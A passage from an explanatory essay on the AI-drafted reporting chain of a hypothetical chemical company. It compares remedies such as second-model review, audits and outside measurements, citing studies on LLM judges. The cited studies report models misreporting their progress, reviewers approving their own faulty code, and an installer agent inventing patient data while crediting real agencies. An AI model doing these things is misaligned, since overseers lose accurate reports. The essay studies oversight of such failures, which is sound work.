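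A vaguer statement can still be honest. Suppose the manager says either "poor", which the board takes to mean 0 to 30, or "fine", which it takes to mean 30 to 100. The board's estimates are then 15 and 65. At a true condition of 30, the manager wants an estimate of 40, which is halfway between those two estimates. The manager therefore prefers to say "poor" below 30 and "fine" above 30, so neither message is a lie.

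A regional manager who hears "poor" expects a condition of 15. A manager whose bias is below 25 points wants the board's estimate to be below 40 and passes the message on, but one whose bias is above 25 would always say "fine". The board would then learn nothing, even though both managers lean the same way. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, proved general results of this kind for pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomizes their messages. Making an intermediary more biased never lets more information through, the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter, and a chain never does better than a direct report. None of these conclusions holds if reporters randomize, and an intermediary can then improve communication in some cases.

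*Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) gives a reason to group people with similar biases even when nobody can check their claims. In a version of its example, two engineers each test a valve once, and a manager estimates the chance that it opens. Before the tests, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best estimate is 1/4 if both tests fail, 1/2 if one fails and 3/4 if both pass. Both engineers want the estimate to be too high by some amount b.

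If both report directly, an engineer who turns a failure into a pass raises the estimate by 1/4. This moves the estimate too far to benefit the engineer unless b is more than half of 1/4, so both are honest only up to b = 1/8. If one engineer instead collects both results and tells the manager only whether both tests failed, the estimate is 1/4 when both failed and 5/8 otherwise. A lie then raises the estimate by 3/8, and both engineers stay honest up to b = 3/16. For biases between 1/8 and 3/16, the manager does better with this chain than with two direct reports. Migrow also found that engineers can be easier to keep honest when they know less about each other's results, which works against grouping them. On balance, the manager in his model groups employees with similar biases and separates those with opposite biases.

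### Do copies of a model fit the theory?

A same-model chain looks like the like-biased chain in these models, but the theory assumes more than a shared direction.

To correct a shared bias, the board has to know its direction, and a model's bias may not have a single direction. Models overstated success on some customer-service tasks and understated their progress on others. The model that moves every rating toward 10 understates serious faults and exaggerates trivial ones. Squintani cites Giovannoni and Seidmann's finding that even a single reporter with verifiable evidence discloses everything only if the reporter's bias has the same direction whatever the truth is.

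The board also has to know that the reporter had the information. Suppose one test record in ten goes missing by accident, so that silence no longer proves concealment. In the chain where both managers lean upward, they can then hide the worst valves, those with a condition below 24. For every 100 valves, 10 records go missing, from valves with an average condition of 50, and the managers hide roughly 22 more, from valves with an average of 12. Together these valves average 24, which is therefore the board's best estimate for any valve it hears nothing about. Even if only one record in a hundred goes missing, the managers can hide everything below 9. Full disclosure returns only as accidental loss approaches zero.

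A reporting chain loses far more than one fact in ten because each level has to shorten what it receives. In the earlier example, only 7 percent of the tanks that a branch didn't mention had an urgent fault. A board that assumed the worst about unmentioned tanks would treat all 86 as urgent. The company could instead require each report to include a line for every relief valve, so that a blank stood out, but this works only for items somebody has thought to list.

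The theory also applies only if reporters respond to how the board interprets their reports. Managers disclose because they know what the board will conclude from silence. A copy that drafts the plant's report usually doesn't know what the board concluded from the last one, and might not use that information well if it did. In the party game *The Chameleon*, all but one of the players know a secret word and give clues about it, while the remaining player, the chameleon, tries to blend in and guess the word. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), GPT-5 players who knew the word won none of their four-player games against a GPT-5 chameleon. They would have won 23 percent by ignoring the word when they chose their clues. They gave away too much, whereas managers usually disclose too little, but they were clearly poor at anticipating what another player would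 infer.

Training can make models more responsive. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a persuasion game from the records of old London criminal trials, in which a prosecutor tries to convince a court. Small models that trained against several kinds of decision-maker shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models that trained only against perfectly rational ones. But the training rewarded persuasion, so a reporter trained this way might learn to get around the board's discount instead of disclosing more.

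Adding five points to every rating therefore works only if the reporter doesn't respond by taking off five more, which a model with fixed weights is less likely to do than an ambitious manager. But treating silence as bad news works only if the reporter responds by disclosing more. If a model softens its reports regardless of how the board reads them, the board can correct the ratings but can't count on getting the missing facts by treating silence as bad news.

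### Where the correction comes from

The company has to measure a bias before it can discount it, and the model's own judgments are not enough for that. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Many of these judges prefer elaborate answers. Suppose a judge's choices imply that a plain answer is worth 5 points and an elaborate one 6. The elaborate answer may really be worth 6, or it may be worth 5 and the judge may add a point for style. Both explanations predict the same verdict in every comparison, so more comparisons don't help. When the researchers collected 26 times as many, they learned nothing more about which explanation was right.

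One way to detect a bias is to obtain trusted labels from people or a better judge. Another is to write the same content in plain and elaborate versions. Any preference between them must be a bias. A company could give the model the same test log in calm and in alarming words, then compare its reports. This needs no expert to rate the reports, but it detects only the biases the tester thought to look for. To learn that the model undervalues valve faults, the company needs somebody who knows how serious they are.

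A wrong correction can make results worse. On one set of test questions where long answers were often worse, a correction based on human verdicts raised a judge's agreement with people from 58 to 86 percent. But in a collection of summaries where the longer ones were better, correcting for length without human verdicts reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest applying a correction only if it matches a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected verdicts do. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials for each number of labels, although the true failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Forty labels from a strong model cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as running the cheap judge on the same items. Reuse spreads that cost, which favors an organization with a single model,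 but labels that require physical checks, such as an engineer's inspection of a valve, cost much more.

A discount that is correct on average can still be wrong in particular cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to differ between kinds of item, because a model may judge some kinds better than others. A discount based on late deliveries might be wrong for valves. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that correction can also turn moderate but real differences in quality into ties. A board that used such a method to rank faults could be left unable to tell which to fix first.

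### When the model changes

The fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues tested differed in both the size and the direction of their bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored elaborate answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to mark them down. GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred elaboration, and GPT-5.1 had almost no preference. Some of these estimates are based on little data, but they suggest that a correction for one model may not work for another, even one from the same company. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* cautioned that a judge's absolute scores would probably fluctuate if the model behind it changed.

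Suppose the board adds five points to every severity rating to offset the model's bias, and an update then removes that bias. From that week, every fault at every plant will look five points too severe. If the updated model also drafts the inspector's reports, the two branches will still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. When one of sixty managers retires, only the correction for that manager goes out of date. If the company knows an update is coming, it could keep the old version of the model or repeat its tests first, which would still be less work than testing sixty people.

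### When the reader is a copy too

The board may also use the model to read the reports it receives. A copy that treats sticking valves as routine won't correct a report that describes one that way. Models used as judges also have biases of their own. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds and found that even strong judges, including the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for every agent and judge, and acknowledges that its results can't distinguish errors peculiar to that family from errors that affect model judges in general. A company that used one model throughout would have the same difficulty.

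A copy of the model can still apply a discount that someone else has worked out. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow a stated rule for revising their beliefs, although small ones often could not. One of these rules discounts evidence by raising its strength to a power below 1. Suppose a report that maintenance is on schedule is four times as likely when all is well as when something is wrong, and the board starts out thinking the two equally likely. At full strength, the report raises the probability that all is well to 80 percent. With a power of one-half, the factor of four becomes two, and the probability rises only to 67 percent. This discount makes the board suitably doubtful, but it doesn't identify which of the twelve plants to check.

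## What makes reports independent of each other again?

Discounting the reports makes the board more doubtful of all twelve plants. To find the plant with the sticking valve, the board needs a second report that doesn't share the first one's omission. The chemical company could change the model that writes the second report, the instructions the model follows, the information it receives, or the route the report takes to the board. So far, the evidence is stronger for changing the information than for changing the model.

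### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts in Korean (ten each of code, technical tutorials and talk scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude and three outside models reviewed the texts in 900 sessions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

Two fresh reviews by Claude had 52.2 percent of their combined findings in common, while a review by Claude and one by an outside model had 37 to 46 percent in common. One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review added 8, for a total of 64 (42.7 percent), while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 added 29 to the same 56, for a total of 85 (56.7 percent).

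GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors by itself, while Claude's other two rounds of fresh reviews found 37 and 29. On the 29 pieces that allow the comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised its total by 1.3 points. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 between them instead of 85.

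Song excluded 14 failed calls and one round of self-reviews from the data. In that round, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. The remaining Claude records also lack raw output to check them against. The 56.7 percent result is at the top of the range for mixed pairs, which found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors across all the rounds. Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

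On code, a fresh Claude review scored higher than any outside model, but on tutorials every outside model scored higher than Claude. A board paper is more like a tutorial, which favors using a second model. However, one of the five errors planted in each piece was an omission, the kind of error closest to the company's problem. Claude caught 19 percent of these omissions and GPT-5.4 caught 21 percent, even though GPT-5.4 could also see the original request.

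Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, give stronger reasons to doubt reviews by models. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished pieces of code without knowing who had written them. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each of these was paired with a correct version by the same author. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Seven reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted 40 to 55 percent of it but also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Each reviewer judged both versions correctly in at most 19 percent of pairs.

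The OpenAI models each accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong code, compared with 37 to 52 percent of the other models'. But they also rejected much more of the others' correct code, so reviewing another model's work mainly made them stricter. If an outside model objects to half of the company's good reports, its objection to the valve report will not stand out.

Song's reviewers listed specific errors, while Cuadron and Gupta's judged the piece as a whole. A second model may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to check than for approving a report. Going through its suggestions still takes time. Nearly three-quarters of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real faults that Claude had not planted.

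### The same model with new instructions

Starting a fresh conversation with the same model is easier than switching models, but in Song's experiment it made no clear difference to which errors Claude found. Claude reviewed every piece both in the conversation where it had written it and in a fresh one. The two kinds of review shared 60 percent of their findings, about as much as two reviews of the same kind.

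Assigning different roles may do more to make reports independent. In a small security review of two programs, Song had three models each look for problems as an attacker, a defender and a designer. One model's findings in two different roles overlapped by 23 percent on average, and two models' findings in the same role overlapped by 15 percent. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the differences may come from reviewers making different false claims.

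The company could also tell each copy to be more skeptical of what it reads. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested such instructions on 23 models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after learning that several other models all disagreed. Instructions that helped models keep their right answers also made them reject more corrections when they were wrong. On a test of general knowledge, the strongest published method raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

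Asking the models to reason first improved both figures, but only on subjects where they could work out the answer. The copy at head office can't work out from "an intermittent valve issue" whether anyone may run the tank. If the company told it to distrust the plants' reports, it would probably distrust the accurate ones too.

### What the reviewer can see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges that had the source document with judges that did not. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on sound and faulty items, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge without the document scored above 0.587, whether the model was cheap or expensive, while every judge with it scored at least 0.775. On another measure of accuracy, Claude Opus without the document did worse than Gemini with it.

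If the company bought a different model for head office but gave it only the regional summaries, that model couldn't check them against the test log. Giving the existing model the log would probably help more.

Even when a reviewer has the records, running it on a different model from the drafter can help it find more problems. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), AI agents installed software and other agents audited the result using screenshots, logs and setup scripts. On ten applications, auditors found all the critical problems whether or not they ran on the same model as the installer. Auditors on a different model found 2.1 more problems per application, mostly minor ones. In one case, the same-model auditor accepted a set of patient data as realistic, but the other auditor read the setup script and found that the installer had typed the data in, despite comments crediting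 real health agencies.

### Another level of review

A company might add a manager to check its reports. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* tested this with teams of five agents that wrote business reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got two reports, one where the manager agent could return work at most twice and one where it could only comment. Each role went at random to one of five models, so the study did not test one model checking itself.

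Letting the manager send work back did not improve the reports. Five AI judges rated the reports from these runs slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72, and somewhat less clear. The runs also used 51.5 percent more tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for. Two people who compared 20 of the pairs of reports had no clear preference. When the manager returned a draft, the writer typically kept 88 percent of it and added qualifications. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the reports were no worse than the others.

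The paper concludes that a manager should send work back only when a factual check fails. This advice is sensible, but the experiment couldn't test it because 85 of the 86 reports already had every checkable specification right. A reviewer at an extra level of the chemical company would have more errors to correct, but couldn't find them by reading only the site report.

### Direct access to the records

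The company could instead let directors, or someone who works for them, read the technicians' notes. This avoids any omissions and softening the model added at any level, but not the technicians' own mistakes. Evidence from coding agents supports this approach, since readers of the full record could answer far more questions than readers of the reports. However, those readers had questions that told them what to look for, which a director with a week of notes from twelve plants does not have.

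The main drawback is therefore reading time. For *HANSEL* (2026), two researchers went through the logs of 96 web tasks carried out by AI agents and marked the steps a person would need in order to check the answer. They marked only about three steps per task, but a reader has to find them. *HANSEL* proposes a tool in which a language model finds and highlights the evidence. This saves time, but it means that a model again selects what the reader sees.

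A fixed rule can avoid that. Whenever a safety test fails, ordinary software could attach the technicians' original sentences to every report up to the board paper. The rule would cover only the kinds of failure somebody had listed, and the company would have to store the technicians' notes where the drafting model can't edit them. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies the same principle to testing agents by taking all its evidence from channels the agents can't manipulate.

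### Random audits by people

Random audits can find omissions that nobody thought to list. Suppose an engineer picks two of the twelve plants at random each week and reads their original logs. The chance of reaching the plant with the sticking valve is 17 percent in the first week and 67 percent over the six weeks before the new valve arrives, so random audits are too slow to be the only protection for one dangerous tank.

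Audits are more likely to expose a bias that all the plants share. If the model is understating the same kind of fault at four plants, the engineer has a 58 percent chance of seeing an example in the first week and an 82 percent chance within two weeks. Finding one example is a reason to check the other plants immediately.

The engineer has to sample tanks rather than sentences from reports, because an omitted fault has no sentence to check. To estimate how many faults the reports missed, the company also needs to know how likely each tank was to be sampled. If the engineer inspects a random tenth of the tanks that no report mentions and finds two urgent faults, those tanks probably have about 20 in all. Two faults found in tanks chosen by instinct would not support that estimate.

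*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking AI judges on random samples drawn with known probabilities, because a judge's error rate can depend on what it reads, and a rate measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's. Its designers have not yet run the proposed procedure with live models. Random inspection of people is a much older idea, and Tullock thought it cheap. At the chemical company, it would take an engineer's time, and the engineer, unlike the present inspector, would have to write up the findings without the model.

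### Measurements from outside

A measurement can reach the board without any person or model choosing to mention it. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta tested something similar with agents that made 20 successive changes to a program, each building on the last. Left alone, the agents finished with fully working code in 51 percent of attempts. When hidden tests checked every change, and agents were told of each failure and given one chance to fix it, the success rate rose to 59 percent. After an agent repaired a mistake, its next change was no more likely to fail than usual, which is a reason to check a report before the next level builds on it.

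The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs needed 47 to 294 more calls to the model per attempt, and some broke code that had worked. With two models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times. So "the valve stuck in two of five tests" should be more useful to a plant than "your report is incomplete".

The checks also remained useful with some false alarms. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct change in ten, success fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct changes removed most of the benefit. False alarms would do more harm in a chemical plant, where work is harder to redo than it is for agents.

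*VeriCUA* (2026) describes two cases where stored data contradicted two AI judges. In one, a user asked an agent for one video, and the agent recorded three clips. Both judges approved the work, but a program that checked the device's media storage found the extra clips. In the other, both judges rejected work that the app's database showed was correct. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such checks help.

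The chemical company could fit a device that tests each relief valve and sends the result straight to the board. That would remove both the model and the plant manager from the reports on those valves. The device would cost money to install and maintain, and it would measure only what it was designed to measure. If the company set the alarm level wrongly, every plant would have the same error.

### Reports written before seeing the others

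Two reports can agree because their authors made the same mistake or because one author followed the other. Writing the reports separately prevents only the second. *POIROT* (2026) tested this with teams of agents that voted on which of them had caused a failure. When agents read one another's self-assessments before voting, the share of unanimous votes rose in all nine combinations of model and test, from a range of 0–39 percent to a range of 30–79 percent. In one of the three tests, a simulated trading firm, most agents had flagged the same innocent analyst, and the others added that analyst to their votes after reading the self-assessments. The team then blamed the wrong agent for most kinds of fault. In the other two tests, the team's accuracy barely changed.

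Such mistakes may also last longer among copies of a model than among people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents recommend songs from their lyrics. Each population ran on one of 13 models. Agents that could see how many recommendations each song already had followed the crowd, usually more than people had in an earlier experiment with recorded music. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward what people chose without seeing the counts, but the models' choices did not reliably do so. More capable models followed the crowd less. The comparison with people is rough because the songs and the task differed.

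An inspector can also sway a model without offering evidence. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made financial estimates for simulated audits, and many changed them after an unsupported challenge from a partner, a peer or an outside reviewer. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never gave way when a finance chief pushed for management's preferred figure, so they seem to resist people with an obvious interest in the answer. A safety inspector has no such interest, so a copy might follow the inspector even when the inspector is wrong.

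The company can require the plant and the inspector to file their first versions before either sees the other's. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which found that models conform more to a majority from their own group, recommends the same for teams of agents. The rule adds little more than a short delay, but it also postpones advice that can supply knowledge a writer lacks, as *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out. To get both independence and shared knowledge, the company can save the first versions and then let the authors compare them. If the first versions already share an omission, copying didn't cause it. This is the case with the valve, since nothing suggests that either author had seen the other's report.

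### Choosing for the chemical company

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | Blind spots peculiar to the first model | Second supplier, more false alarms | Tested on planted errors, but the gain may come from a stronger model |
| New instructions | Some habits of attention | Almost none, but may block corrections | Tested, with mixed results |
| Extra level of review | Little, unless the reviewer can check facts | Half as many tokens again | Tested, with no gain in quality |
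| Direct access to records | The model's omissions and softening | Reading time | Tested with AI readers, not with boards |
| Random human audits | Omissions nobody expected, in the places sampled | Engineers' time | Old practice for people, only proposed for AI judges |
| Outside measurements | The model's influence over whatever they measure | Equipment, false alarms | Tested on software |
| Separate first versions | Copying between authors | Short delay | Tested on teams of agents |

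Suppose every copy of the model leaves out the instruction not to run the tank. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that Claude's review had missed, or 31 percent. If a different model did as well on plant notes, the board would have about a three in ten chance of learning about the instruction from the inspector's report. If that model read only the site report, the chance would be zero. The weekly audit would have a two in three chance of reaching the plant within six weeks. The board would see the instruction in the first week if a rule attached the technicians' words to every failed safety test.

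The company should therefore start with the attachment rule, since it already knows that relief valves matter. It should also have the inspector write the main finding personally, which needs no new software and restores the check the safety office was supposed to provide. Audits should come next, because they can reveal what the rule misses. After that, a second model is worth adding if it can read the original notes and somebody has time to review its objections.
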